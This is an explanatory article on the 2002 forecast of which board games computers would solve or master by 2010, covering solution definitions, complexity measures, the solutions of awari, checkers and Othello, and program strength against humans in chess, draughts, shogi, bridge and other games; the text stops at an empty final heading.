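# The 2002 forecast of which board games computers would solve or master by 2010

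## What did the 2002 paper predict, and in what terms?

In January 2002 H. Jaap van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck published "Games solved: Now and in the future" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed the board games that computers had solved, meaning that the result of perfect play was known, and forecast how well programs would play fifteen games by 2010. They expected computers to have solved three of these by then: awari (an African game of sowing and capturing seeds), Othello and checkers. They expected the best programs to still play full-size Go like amateurs.

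Van den Herik had worked on the subject for some twenty years. He wrote his doctoral thesis on computer chess in 1983 and in the same year turned the newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association into a journal, as he recalls in *Computer chess* (2018). In the 1990s he and Uiterwijk belonged to a group in Maastricht that studied search methods for games. Van Rijswijck worked on Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. In *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, Müller (2023) credits him with completely solving Hex for boards up to 6×6 in 2000.

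Their article closed a double issue of the journal on games and puzzles. *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 134*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists an introduction by van den Herik and Jonathan Schaeffer, then articles on the chess machine Deep Blue and on Hex, shogi, Go, backgammon, poker and Scrabble. People who had built leading programs wrote several of these, so the forecasters were well placed to know the state of computer play in each game.

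The description of the article below relies on later accounts. The main source for the forecast is Hsu (2013), *Games solved*, lecture slides in which Tsan-sheng Hsu of Academia Sinica in Taiwan presented the article. Scheuring (2010), *Solved Games (I)*, a seminar talk at Darmstadt, adds some details, and Müller's talk updates the survey.

The survey covered two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and with perfect information, both players can always see the whole position. That excludes games of chance such as backgammon and games with hidden cards such as bridge. Scheuring notes that the survey also left out games like Nim, which people can solve mathematically without a computer.

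The forecast was less strict and included backgammon, bridge and Scrabble, probably because it built on an earlier list of games from the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs that began in 1989. "Solved" would need a different meaning for these three games. For example, a bridge player who cannot see the other hands may have to choose at random between plays, so perfect play secures an average over many deals instead of a fixed result.

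### Three degrees of "solved"

The 2002 paper takes its terms from Victor Allis's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*. They are based on a game's game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, loss or draw) when both sides play perfectly. A game is ultra-weakly solved when researchers know the value of the starting position, even if they don't know how to achieve it. It is weakly solved when they have a strategy that achieves that value from the starting position against any opponent. It is strongly solved when they have a perfect strategy for every legal position, including positions that only bad play could produce.

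A strong solution is also a weak one, and a weak solution also gives the game's value, since the solving program can play both sides of a game and the result is the value. Allis required that the strategy in a weak or strong solution run on reasonable resources, which he took to be a modern computer and a few minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because a program that searched every line to the end would play perfectly given enough time.

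A program that has weakly solved a game can still play it rather poorly. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, so a program that has weakly solved it need only draw every game, and it may miss a win when its opponent blunders. If a game is a win for the first player, a weak solution doesn't guarantee that the program plays well when it moves second. Allis still counted a weakly solved game as solved, reasoning that a program playing both sides equally often would never lose a match.

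An ultra-weak solution can establish who wins a game without giving a winning strategy, as it does in Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of six-sided cells. Red tries to link the left and right edges with an unbroken chain, and blue tries to link top and bottom. John Nash proved in 1949 that the first player can always win, without finding out how.

The proof first rules out draws, using an argument given in Hsu's *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2024), a later version of the slides. If the board is full and red has not linked the left and right sides, the blue cells bordering all the red cells connected to the right edge form a continuous wall from top to bottom, which is a winning chain for blue. If red has no cells on the right edge, that edge is itself the wall. The argument depends on the six-sided cells, which leave no diagonal gaps. On a square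 grid like Go's, two crossing chains can block each other and leave neither side connected. The lack of gaps also prevents both players from winning at once in Hex, so every finished game has exactly one winner.

Nash's second step is now called strategy stealing:

1. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
2. The first player puts a stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on follows that strategy as if moving second, with the colours and edges swapped.
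3. If the strategy requires a cell that the ignored stone already occupies, the first player puts a new stone anywhere and ignores that one instead.
4. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player wins too. Both players cannot win, so the supposed strategy does not exist.

Since the game is finite and has no draws, one player must have a winning strategy, and the second player has already been ruled out, so it must be the first. The argument doesn't show which opening move to choose or what to play after it. It also covers only the empty board, and it doesn't apply to games with draws or to games in which an extra move can do harm.

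Some Hex players use a fairer rule, in which one player makes the opening move and the other then chooses which colour to take. This version is a win for the player who chooses, but again this result doesn't provide a winning strategy. Researchers found strategies one board size at a time. They solved 7×7 Hex in 2001. According to Hsu's slides, 8×8 was unlikely to be solved without fundamental breakthroughs, but it was solved in 2009.

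### Two measures of size

The paper compared games using two numbers that Allis had defined. One of them, state-space complexity, is the number of legal positions that can arise from the start of the game. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to count exactly. Each of its nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Because the players alternate, there must be as many crosses as noughts or one more, which reduces the number to 6,046. Removing the positions in which play continued after somebody had three in a row leaves 5,478.

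Game-tree complexity, which the accounts also call decision complexity, measures the search needed to establish the value of a game. It is the number of end points in a tree that starts from the opening position, branches at every legal move and goes just deep enough to establish that value. For most games nobody can compute this number, so researchers estimate it from the average number of legal moves and the average length of a game. Most games of tic-tac-toe between competent players fill the board, with nine choices for the first move, eight for the second and so on, which gives 9! = 362,880. This is far more than the 5,478 positions in the game because the tree counts a position again for each order of moves that reaches it.

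The gap between the number of positions and the number of end points in the game tree is wider in larger games. Allis estimated that connect-four has about 10¹⁴ positions. With four choices per move and 36 moves per game, its tree has more than 10²¹ end points. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, skips lines that cannot affect the result. With ideal move ordering, it examines roughly the square root of the total number of end points.

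One way to solve a game is to work out and store the value of every position, so the number of positions limits which games this method can solve. In 1994 Allis put the limit at about 10¹¹ positions. "Games solved: Now and in the future" (2002) predicted that it would rise to 10¹³, Scheuring reports. Awari has about 10¹² positions in Hsu's table of complexities, which is within the predicted limit. Checkers has about 10²¹ and Othello about 10²⁸, so a prediction that computers would solve those two had to rest on something other than listing every position.

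### The earlier forecast for 2000

Van den Herik had made a similar forecast in 1990, when he, Allis and I. S. Herschberg predicted how strong programs would be in 2000. They published it in 1991 as "Which games will survive?". They covered the fifteen games on Allis's list from the Computer Olympiads and split Go into two entries, one for the 19×19 board and one for the 9×9 board.

The 2002 paper uses five grades taken from earlier work. The highest is "solved". "Over champion" means that programs are clearly better than the best human, "world champion" that they equal the best human, and "grand master" that they beat most human players. The lowest is "amateur". Only "solved" describes the game itself. The other four compare programs with people, so a program can reach "over champion" even if the result of perfect play is unknown.

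The 1990 forecast listed five games that would be solved by 2000, and four were: connect-four, qubic (tic-tac-toe on a 4×4×4 cube), nine men's morris and go-moku (five in a row). This record looks slightly better than it was, because two of the games had already been solved when the forecast was made. Oren Patashnik solved qubic in 1980, and James Allen and Allis each solved connect-four in 1988. Of the three games still open, nine men's morris and go-moku were solved by 1994, and awari was solved in 2002.

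Renju is a form of go-moku that forbids the first player certain strong moves. The forecasters had expected programs to surpass the best humans at it without solving it, but Wágner and Virág solved it in 2000. In chess, the forecasters had expected programs to equal the world champion, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bridge and 9×9 Go programs fell short of the grand master grade.

### The forecast for 2010

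The table sets the two forecasts side by side, as Hsu's slides report them.

| Grade | Forecast for 2000, made in 1990 | Forecast for 2010, published in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Connect-four, qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku, awari | Awari, Othello, checkers |
| Over champion | Checkers, renju, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon | Chess, 10×10 draughts, Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action |
| World champion | Chess, 10×10 draughts | 9×9 Go, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons |
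| Grand master | 9×9 Go, Chinese chess, bridge | Bridge, shogi |
| Amateur | 19×19 Go | 19×19 Go |

Lines of Action has its own row at the bottom of Hsu's table, and its grade is the least certain in the list. Hsu dates the newer forecast to 2000 and Scheuring dates it to 2001, so it was made nine or ten years before 2010 and published eight years before that date.

Five games had left the list since 1990, all of them solved. The four new games were Lines of Action, Amazons, shogi and Hex. In Lines of Action, each player tries to gather all of their pieces into one connected group. In Amazons, the pieces move like chess queens and shoot arrows that block squares for the rest of the game, until one side cannot move. Shogi is Japanese chess, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

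The other eleven entries appear in both columns, and none moved by more than one grade. Checkers and Othello rose from over champion to solved, chess and draughts from world champion to over champion, and 9×9 Go and Chinese chess from grand master to world champion. The remaining five stayed where they were. For awari and bridge, this repeated a prediction that had not come true by 2000. Scrabble and backgammon were already at the highest grade that readily makes sense for games of chance, and Scheuring reports that the authors expected nearly perfect play in Scrabble. Full-size Go stayed at the bottom. The authors in effect predicted another decade of steady progress in most games and very little in Go.

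The table has a single grade for "solved" and does not specify the degree of solution. The natural reading is a weak solution, since that was Allis's threshold and Müller also uses it as the default. The grades that compare programs with people specify no test, such as a match of a certain length or a time limit, so deciding whether a program equals or clearly surpasses the best human is partly a matter of judgement.

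The forecast gives each game a single grade, with no probability. The table does not show whether the authors were as sure of Othello as of awari, although Othello has about 10¹⁶ times as many positions. Readers can count hits and misses and measure how many grades off each miss was, but they cannot check whether the authors' confidence was justified.

The table stops at 2010. Neither Scheuring nor Müller gives one for 2020, and none appears in the 2013 or 2024 version of Hsu's slides or in Hsu (2015), *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*.

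## Which games were solved as predicted, and did the reasoning hold?

Researchers have now solved all three games that the forecasters expected to be solved by 2010. They solved awari in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but did not solve Othello until 2023, thirteen years late. The forecasters also had a theory of what makes a game solvable, and these results are a test of that theory.

### Four kinds of game

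Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck divided games into four groups by whether their state-space complexity (the number of positions) and game-tree complexity (the size of the search tree) are low or high. The table gives one example of each group, with Hsu's figures for the number of positions and then the size of the tree.

| | Low game-tree complexity | High game-tree complexity |
|---|---|---|
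| Low state-space complexity | Any method works: connect-four (10¹⁴, 10²¹) | Only brute force can work: nine men's morris (10¹⁰, 10⁵⁰) |
| High state-space complexity | Only knowledge-based methods can work: go-moku (10¹⁰⁵, 10⁷⁰) | No method works: 19×19 Go (10¹⁷², 10³⁶⁰) |

Brute-force methods compute the values of positions in bulk and need little knowledge of the game beyond its rules. Knowledge-based methods use facts about the game to skip most of the game tree. Both worked for connect-four. James Allen solved it with a fast search of the tree, and Allis used nine strategic rules about threats. Discover's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* reports an exact count of 4,531,985,219,092 positions for connect-four, fewer than Allis had estimated.

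In go-moku, knowledge can make up for the enormous number of positions. A player with four stones in a row and an empty point at one end threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent has only one useful reply. The player can dictate the opponent's moves by making one threat after another, until a single stone creates two threats and the opponent can block only one. Allis's program searched for such sequences. It let the opponent play every possible answer to a threat at once, so a sequence that still won needed no further checking.

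No fixed cutoff for tree size would produce this division, which classes nine men's morris as having a large tree at 10⁵⁰ and go-moku as having a small one at 10⁷⁰. The groups seem to reflect how people had solved the games as much as the numbers.

### Awari: storing every position

The prediction for Awari was the simplest of the three, since the game has few enough positions to list them all. Players sow stones around two rows of six pits, which hold 48 stones at the start. A player captures when the last stone sown brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, and wins by capturing more than 24.

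Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, used retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games. Captured stones never return to the board, so a position with ten stones can only lead to positions with ten or fewer. This allowed them to build one database for each number of stones:

1. The program starts with the positions in which the game is over, whose values follow from the rules.
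2. It steps back to the positions one move earlier and gives each a value as soon as the values of the positions after it settle the matter.
3. It repeats this until nothing changes. In the positions left over, play can go round in circles, and the rule for repeated positions fixes their value.
4. It adds a stone and starts again, using the finished databases whenever a move captures something.

Romein and Bal computed 889,063,398,406 positions in all and found that awari is a draw. Their largest database, for 48 stones, held over 200 billion positions. They built none for 47 stones because a capture removes at least two.

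Memory was the main obstacle. An earlier parallel method would have needed more than 350 gigabytes, but the 144 processors had only 72 gigabytes in total. The researchers split the databases among the machines. When a processor needed a value stored elsewhere, it sent the calculation to that machine and went on with other work. The computation took 51 hours.

Other researchers had tried a method that needed less computation, combining databases for up to 40 stones with a search forward from the opening. It failed because the search did not reach positions in the databases soon enough.

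Romein and Bal's solution of awari is a strong one, meaning it covers every reachable position, so they could use it to check the moves in earlier games. At the 2000 Computer Olympiad, the two leading programs chose a best move 82% and 87% of the time. The winner made 13 mistakes in the deciding game. Romein and Bal estimated that a player using the database would beat either program by about 27 stones to 21.

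### Checkers: searching from both ends

Checkers has about 5×10²⁰ positions, 50 million times the 10¹³ that the forecasters expected to become the limit for listing every position in a game. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved it by listing only the positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 3.9×10¹³. They stored the exact value of each and searched forward from the opening until play reached one of them. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and the search often reaches a stored position soon.

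In the forward search, one program stored the unfinished proof and chose which positions to examine next, and other programs tried to solve them. The first program used proof-number search, a method Allis had helped to invent, which favours the line that seems to need the fewest further positions to settle. The University of Alberta (2007) announced the result, a draw, on 29 April 2007.

This works so far above the enumeration limit because a weak solution needs only a strategy from the starting position, with one reply to each move the opponent could make. Suppose each player always has eight moves and a game lasts ten moves in all. There are 8¹⁰ lines of play, about a billion. A strategy for one player fixes that player's five moves, which leaves 8⁵ = 32,768 lines to check. Proving a draw requires one such strategy for each side.

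Tournament checkers has about 300 three-move openings, but the team had to solve only 19. Over 100 of the others are duplicates, and the rest cannot affect the result. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Even including the databases, the proof used less than one in three million of all checkers positions. A strong solution would need a value for all 5×10²⁰ positions, which was far too much data to store.

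The timing makes this prediction more impressive than it may look. Schaeffer's team had completed the databases for up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years, and then stopped because the problem was still too hard. When the team started again in 2001, it rebuilt the same databases in a month. The forecast dates from about that time. Schaeffer co-wrote the introduction to the journal issue in which it appeared, so the forecasters may well have known of his team's plans.

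The prediction of 10¹³ positions concerned listing every position in a game, so it is more fairly compared with the ten-piece checkers databases, which the team finished in 2005 and which slightly exceed 10¹³ positions. Scheuring instead compares it with the solution of checkers as a whole, and so treats it as far exceeded. Irving (2014), in *Pentago is a First Player Win*, later applied retrograde analysis to a whole game of 3.0×10¹⁵ positions, in four hours on a supercomputer. The predicted limit was therefore about right for 2010 but too low soon afterwards.

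### Othello: right about the game, wrong about the date

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of enemy discs trapped between two of their own. Discs never leave the board, so the game does not shrink towards a small set of endings as checkers does. Each move fills one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, so a game lasts at most 60 moves and no position can recur.

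Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, relied on forward search:

1. He listed the positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations once. There were 2,958,551. An existing Othello program, Edax, estimated the value of each.
2. He chose 2,587 of these positions so that, if the estimates for all of them were correct, the game had to be a draw.
3. From each one he searched forward to positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified Edax solved about 1.5 billion of these exactly.
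4. When an exact value contradicted an estimate, his program worked out which further positions the proof required and solved those too. It repeated this until the proof was complete.

All 2,587 estimates held, so Othello is a draw, as experts had expected. Edax searched about 1.5×10¹⁸ of an estimated 10²⁸ positions, or roughly one in 6.5 billion. That was far fewer than Allis had predicted, but about ten thousand times as many as the forward search in checkers examined. At the speed Takizawa reports, the search would have taken a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

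Much of this effort went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. A strong player can ignore such positions, but a solver has to prove that every bad move is bad. Müller gives this as the main reason neural networks have helped less with solving games than with playing them. Evaluating a position with a network is slow, and a solver has to deal with huge numbers of positions that no sensible player would reach.

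Takizawa says his result only just qualifies as a weak solution. His program looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to choose moves, which takes a lot of computation in some close positions. Like other weak solutions, it may not take full advantage of an opponent's blunder. He proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution that would always find the best move. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) presents one for Othello on a 6×6 board.

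### Solutions the forecast did not list

Fanorona, the national board game of Madagascar, was not among the fifteen games. Its players start with 22 pieces each on a 5×9 board and capture whole lines of enemy pieces by moving towards or away from them. *Best Play in Fanorona Leads to Draw* (Schadd, Winands and colleagues, 2008) describes how a team that included Van den Herik and Uiterwijk solved it in 2007. Like the Alberta group, the team combined proof-number search with endgame databases, which covered positions with up to seven pieces. Building the databases took a desktop computer several months, and the final search took another machine just over a week.

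Fanorona has about as many positions as checkers, 10²¹, and a much larger game tree, 10⁴⁶ against 10³¹, so by the two measures it should have been harder. But players capture so many pieces early on that, on average, fewer than eight of the original 44 remain after 21 moves. In a simulation, stopping each game when it reached the seven-piece endgame databases cut the estimated tree from 10⁴⁶ to about 10²⁵. Schadd and colleagues concluded that neither measure accounts for how quickly a game reaches its endgame.

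Hex progressed faster than Hsu's remark about 8×8 boards suggests. Müller dates a winning strategy for the central opening on 8×8 to 2002, the year the survey appeared. Because the first player can choose that opening, this strategy amounts to a weak solution. Ryan Hayward's group in Alberta solved all the other 8×8 opening moves in 2009. Researchers then completed 9×9 and, in 2013, solved the central opening on 10×10. The work depended on the new idea of dividing the board into regions where a player can guarantee a connection whatever the opponent does. Readers may disagree about whether this was the "fundamental breakthrough" Hsu called for in the slides.

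More recent solutions have involved smaller games. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports that one desktop processor solved all 15,765,750 possible starting layouts of the game in 92 minutes. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a single-player puzzle on a reduced board. Siefke (2025) worked on the Hawaiian game konane on boards up to 8×8, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds values for small Go boards.

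The forecasters did not expect computers to solve 10×10 draughts or chess by 2010, and both remain unsolved. Maastricht University's *International Draughts*, an undated web page, describes draughts as far from being solved. For chess, which starts with 32 pieces, Müller lists complete endgame databases for seven pieces and unfinished work on eight. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) contains a proof that the rules on repeated positions do not affect the result of chess under perfect play. A solver could therefore treat the first repetition as a draw, but the result under perfect play is still unknown. Takizawa suggests that chess will be the next major game to be solved, and adds that this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

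### Which measure mattered more?

Hsu and Scheuring give conflicting accounts of the 2002 paper's main conclusion. In the abstract as Hsu gives it, "decision complexity", which Hsu uses to mean game-tree complexity, matters more than state-space complexity. Scheuring summarizes the paper as concluding the opposite, that having few positions helps more than having a small game tree.

The conflict may come from the term "decision complexity". Heule and Rothkrantz's *Solving games* defines it as the number of decisions needed to store a solution, which can be far smaller than the whole game tree. Schadd and colleagues also distinguish it from game-tree complexity, and offer it as a possible reason why fanorona was easier to solve than its tree suggested. If the abstract used the term in this narrower sense, both statements could be true. The ranking would then be of little use for forecasting,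 because nobody knows how large a solution is until they have a good idea of how to find one.

The outcomes give only limited support to either ranking.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 1980 |
| Connect-four | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | 1988 |
| Nine men's morris | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | by 1994 |
| Go-moku | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | by 1994 |
| Renju | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 2000 |
| Awari | 10¹² | 10³² | 2002 |
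| Checkers | 10²¹ | 10³¹ | 2007 |
| Fanorona | 10²¹ | 10⁴⁶ | 2007 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | 2023 |
| 10×10 draughts | 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁴ | Unsolved |
| Chess | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ | Unsolved |

From awari onwards, the games were solved in order of their number of positions. This supports Scheuring's version, as does fanorona, which has a larger game tree than checkers but was not harder to solve. However, Allis solved go-moku about thirty years before Othello was solved, even though go-moku has more positions and a larger game tree. Draughts is close to Othello on both measures, yet the forecasters put only Othello under "solved". A small number of positions is good evidence that brute force will work, but a large number is much weaker evidence that other methods will fail.

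Hsu's version of the abstract also reports a clear link between the advantage of moving first and the effort needed to solve a game. One reason to expect this link is that proving a win requires a winning strategy for one side, while proving a draw requires a safe strategy for both. Of the games in the table, four of the five solved by 2000 are wins for the first player, and all four solved since then are draws. The later games also tend to be harder in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the first-move advantage.

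Heule and Rothkrantz, writing after the solution of awari and before that of checkers, rejected the fourfold division. Awari is smaller than qubic on both measures, they pointed out, yet qubic was the first of these games to fall and awari the latest. They argued that a game's solvability depends on which techniques apply to it, and they found four that had been essential:

- Retrograde analysis suits games that lose pieces as they go on.
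- Tables of positions already examined help when many orders of moves lead to the same position, or to mirror images of it.
- Threat sequences work when a player can threaten to win at once, as in go-moku.
- Pattern strategies work when one part of the board can decide the game, as in Hex.

"Games Solved: Now and in the Future" compared games by the number of positions for which a proof must store a move or strategy. Qubic needed 2,929, go-moku 138,790 and awari 889 billion. These counts explain much better why qubic was solved first of the three. However, the count depends on how much a program calculates during play. Takizawa's proof of Othello rests on about 1.5 billion solved positions, far fewer than awari's, because the Othello program Edax recalculates the rest of the game when needed.

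Heule and Rothkrantz's approach was also easier to apply to the past than to the future. They expected both checkers and Hex to be weakly solved within the decade, and their table listed Hex at 15×15. They were right about checkers, but by 2023 solvers had got only as far as the central opening of Hex on a 10×10 board. They conceded that it takes time and effort to find out which techniques fit a game and how much those techniques help.

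New techniques can also change the answer. At the time of the forecast, the only patterns that had helped solve a game were made by hand. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes a program that records which region of the board a solution depends on and can reuse the solution wherever that region recurs, regardless of the rest of the board. The program also solves positions again to make these regions smaller.

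## How strong did programs become in the games not expected to be solved?

By the end of 2010, programs had reached the forecast level in at least four of the ten games in this group: chess, Chinese chess, shogi and bridge. They fell one grade short in 10×10 draughts. For the other five games, results against top human players are too few, or depend too much on luck, to show whether programs reached the forecast level.

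| Game | Forecast for 2010 | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Over champion | Met | Deep Fritz beat the world champion 4–2 in 2006 |
| 10×10 draughts | Over champion | Missed by one grade | Maximus lost 7–5 to a former world champion in 2012 |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Undecidable | Quackle and a former world champion won two games each in 2011 |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Undecidable, probably met | TD-Gammon lost narrowly to the world champion in 1998 |
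| Lines of Action | Over champion | Undecidable | Results between programs |
| Chinese chess | World champion | Met | A computer beat five grandmasters 11–9 in 2006 |
| Hex | World champion | Undecidable | Results between programs |
| Amazons | World champion | Undecidable | Results between programs |
| Bridge | Grand master | Met | Jack beat three of seven leading Dutch pairs in the mid-2000s |
| Shogi | Grand master | Met | Akara 2010 beat a leading woman professional in 2010 |

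### Chess

When the forecasters wrote, the best evidence of how well computers played chess was Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov in 1997, which was too close to show that the machine was clearly better. In June 2005 Hydra, a machine with 32 processors, beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, 5½–½. The following year Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in Bonn, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006).

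Each match lasted only six games. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the statistician Jeff Sonas pointed out that the usual formula gives Hydra a rating above 3000 for scoring 5½ points out of 6, the same as it would for 55 out of 60. His own method, which accounts for the number of games, put the performance at about 2850. That was probably the best by any computer by then, but Anatoly Karpov and Bobby Fischer had both done better against human opponents.

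Conditions also differed from match to match. Adams had no copy of Hydra to practise against, whereas Kasparov and Kramnik had spent months studying the programs they faced in earlier matches. ChessBase reported that in Bonn, Kramnik could watch Deep Fritz's opening book on a monitor until the program left it. Because he lost despite this advantage, his defeat is better evidence of the program's strength than Adams's heavier one.

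Chess programs also did well on machines less powerful than Deep Blue. At Bilbao in 2004, Fritz scored 3½ out of 4 against three leading grandmasters while running on an ordinary laptop. *Schwarzman versus Maximus* (van Horssen, 2012) reports that Deep Fritz examined 8 million positions per second against Kramnik, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Van Horssen considered chess programs superhuman by then. These results are enough to count the forecast as met, several years early.

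The forecasters' scale cannot show how far above the champion a program is. After Hydra's win, David Levy, who founded the Computer Olympiad, suggested measuring this by starting the human with an extra pawn and raising the handicap as programs improve. In practice, developers now mostly measure chess programs against each other. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself, won 28 games against the leading program Stockfish and drew the other 72, as van den Herik recounts.

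### 10×10 draughts

Draughts programs fell short of the forecast that they would keep pace with chess programs. In April 2012 Alexander Schwarzman, a three-time world champion then ranked second in the world, beat the program Maximus 7–5. He won one game and drew five, with two points for a win and one for a draw.

Maximus was not the strongest program available. Van Horssen, its author, used the match to estimate how good the strongest one was:

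1. Schwarzman had a rating of 2410 and judged that Maximus played at about 2350, which agreed with its result in the match.
2. The leading program, Kingsrow, had scored about 60% against Maximus in 158 fast games. On the usual rating scale, a 60–40 score corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points.
3. That put Kingsrow at about 2420. The reigning world champion, Alexander Georgiev, had 2445, and the former champion Ton Sijbrands had 2476.

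The best draughts program was therefore roughly equal to the best humans, which is the "world champion" grade that Van den Herik and his colleagues had forecast for draughts by 2000. The estimate is rough because it combines a six-game match with a series of fast games between programs. But it dates from more than a year after the 2010 deadline, when programs and computers had had time to improve, so programs were probably not clearly ahead in 2010.

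The programs' results had looked better in earlier matches. In 2002, Flits beat Johan Krajenbrink, third in the 2001 world championship, by 13–7. In 2003, Buggy beat the world number eight, N'Diaga Samb, 9–3, and Flits drew all seven games against Guntis Valneris, the 1994 world champion. As of 2012, no program had played a serious match against a reigning champion.

Frequent draws in draughts make it hard to show that one player is stronger than another. Kingsrow won 30 of its 158 games against Maximus, lost one and drew 127. It was obviously the stronger program, but at that rate it would win only about one game in a six-game match. A program could therefore be much stronger than the world champion and still fail to show it in a match of normal length.

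The game also suits human players better than chess does. Ordinary pieces cannot move backwards, so placing them badly can matter much later. Van Horssen suggested that a sacrifice for long-term advantage might take 20 moves by each side, or 40 in all, to show its benefit. Maximus looked about 24 moves ahead on average, not counting forced ones. It made one of its mistakes in the game it lost because its evaluation included the value of its own piece about to become a king, but not the fact that Schwarzman would soon have a king as well.

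RoepStoep writes in *Scan learns Frisian and Antidraughts* that Scan is widely regarded as the strongest draughts program and has won every recent Computer Olympiad. Those results show progress against other programs, but do not by themselves show that Scan is stronger than the best human.

### Scrabble and backgammon

In September 2011 the Scrabble program Quackle played four games against the former world champion Adam Logan in Toronto. Quackle won the first two games, Logan won the last two, and Quackle finished 28 points ahead overall (Chew 2011, *2011 TISO*).

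That margin means very little. In a series of games between two programs reported in *Beyond Leave Tables* (2025), the programs' scores had standard deviations of 70 and 61 points. If the two scores in a game are independent, the total margin over four games has a standard deviation of about 190 points. Counting wins does not help much. A program that won 55% of its games against the champion would need about 400 games for its lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

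There is some evidence that Scrabble programs were already close to the level of the best human players. Maven was among the first to defeat championship-level players, according to *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble* (2011). HastyBot, a very simple program, adds the points for each possible move to a value for the tiles it would keep, and plays the move with the highest total. It ignores the opponent's replies and makes mistakes in the endgame, but in *Beyond Leave Tables* its author would still bet that only a few dozen people in the world could beat it over 100 games.

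If that is right, perfect knowledge of the dictionary is most of what a program needs to be over champion, and a program better than HastyBot might well be. But even a few dozen exceptions mean that HastyBot is not over champion, and Quackle's four games are too few to show that Quackle was. Developers can play far more games between programs. HastyBot's author needed a neural network and several attempts to beat it, and the best version won 51.7% of 255,626 games, an advantage too small to detect in any match a human could play.

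Dice cause the same problem in backgammon. In 1998 the world champion, Malcolm Davis, beat TD-Gammon by eight points over 100 games. TD-Gammon was an IBM program that had trained on about 1.5 million games against itself. Both sides' analysis suggested that it had played at least as well as Davis, apart from one disastrous decision to double the stakes, which may have lost it the match.

The backgammon forecast required only a modest improvement to an already excellent program. By 2010 serious players were using backgammon programs to find and grade their mistakes, as they still do. They would be unlikely to do this if they thought the champions knew better, so the forecast was probably right. Proving it would take a match of thousands of games.

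### Shogi and Chinese chess

For shogi, the forecast was only that programs would beat most human players. Akara 2010, a system that chose its moves by a vote among four programs, beat Ichiyo Shimizu in a six-hour game in October 2010. Kyodo News (2010) reported that Shimizu had won 45 titles, more than any other woman. A program that can beat a professional of that standard can beat nearly all players, so the forecast was correct.

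It is harder to tell whether programs had already gone further. Since October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association had barred professionals from playing computers in public without its permission. The last game it had allowed was in March 2007, when Akira Watanabe, one of the top players, beat the program Bonanza. There were too few official games to rank the best program of 2010 precisely among the professionals, and the win over Shimizu does not show that it equalled the best of them.

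Shogi programs improved quickly after that. Hsu lists a program's win in 2011–12 over a 68-year-old former holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. In 2017 the program Ponanza won both games against the reigning Meijin, Amahiko Sato. Later that year AlphaZero beat Elmo, the computer shogi champion, winning 90 games out of 100 and losing eight. Shogi programs therefore moved from "grand master" to "over champion" within about seven years of 2010, the date the forecast was for.

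The prediction for Chinese chess was bolder because programs would have to equal the world champion. In a 2004 ICGA Journal article, four programmers and researchers in the field wrote that a program would beat a top human player before 2010. Van den Herik, the journal's editor, introduced the article by saying they expected the world champion to lose. Beating a top player is a different test from beating the world champion, and the 2002 grades leave similar room for interpretation.

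In Beijing in August 2006, a supercomputer beat a team of five Chinese grandmasters by 11 points to 9. Xu Yinchuan, one of the strongest players in the world, then drew two games against it. These results fulfil the researchers' prediction but not van den Herik's version. They also fit the "world champion" grade, which requires only equality, though twelve games is a small sample.

Hsu writes that Chinese chess programs have played at the level of a professional seventh dan since 2007. Many players can hold the same dan rank, so this confirms that the programs were very strong but doesn't compare them with the champion. In his 2024 slides, Hsu writes that progress continues but that researchers have reported little of it lately.

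### Bridge

The forecast required bridge programs to reach only the "grand master" grade, which they had missed in 2000. In the mid-2000s the program Jack played 196 deals against seven leading Dutch pairs, including reigning European champions. It beat three of the pairs and lost narrowly overall. This put Jack well above most human players, so the forecast was met.

Bridge programs are hard to compare with people because the game has two parts. Partners first bid, using an agreed code to exchange information about their cards, and then play the hand. In 2022 the program NooK outscored eight world champions in Paris. But the contest left out the bidding and tested only the play of one type of contract, so it does not show that a program is over champion in the complete game.

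### Lines of Action, Hex and Amazons

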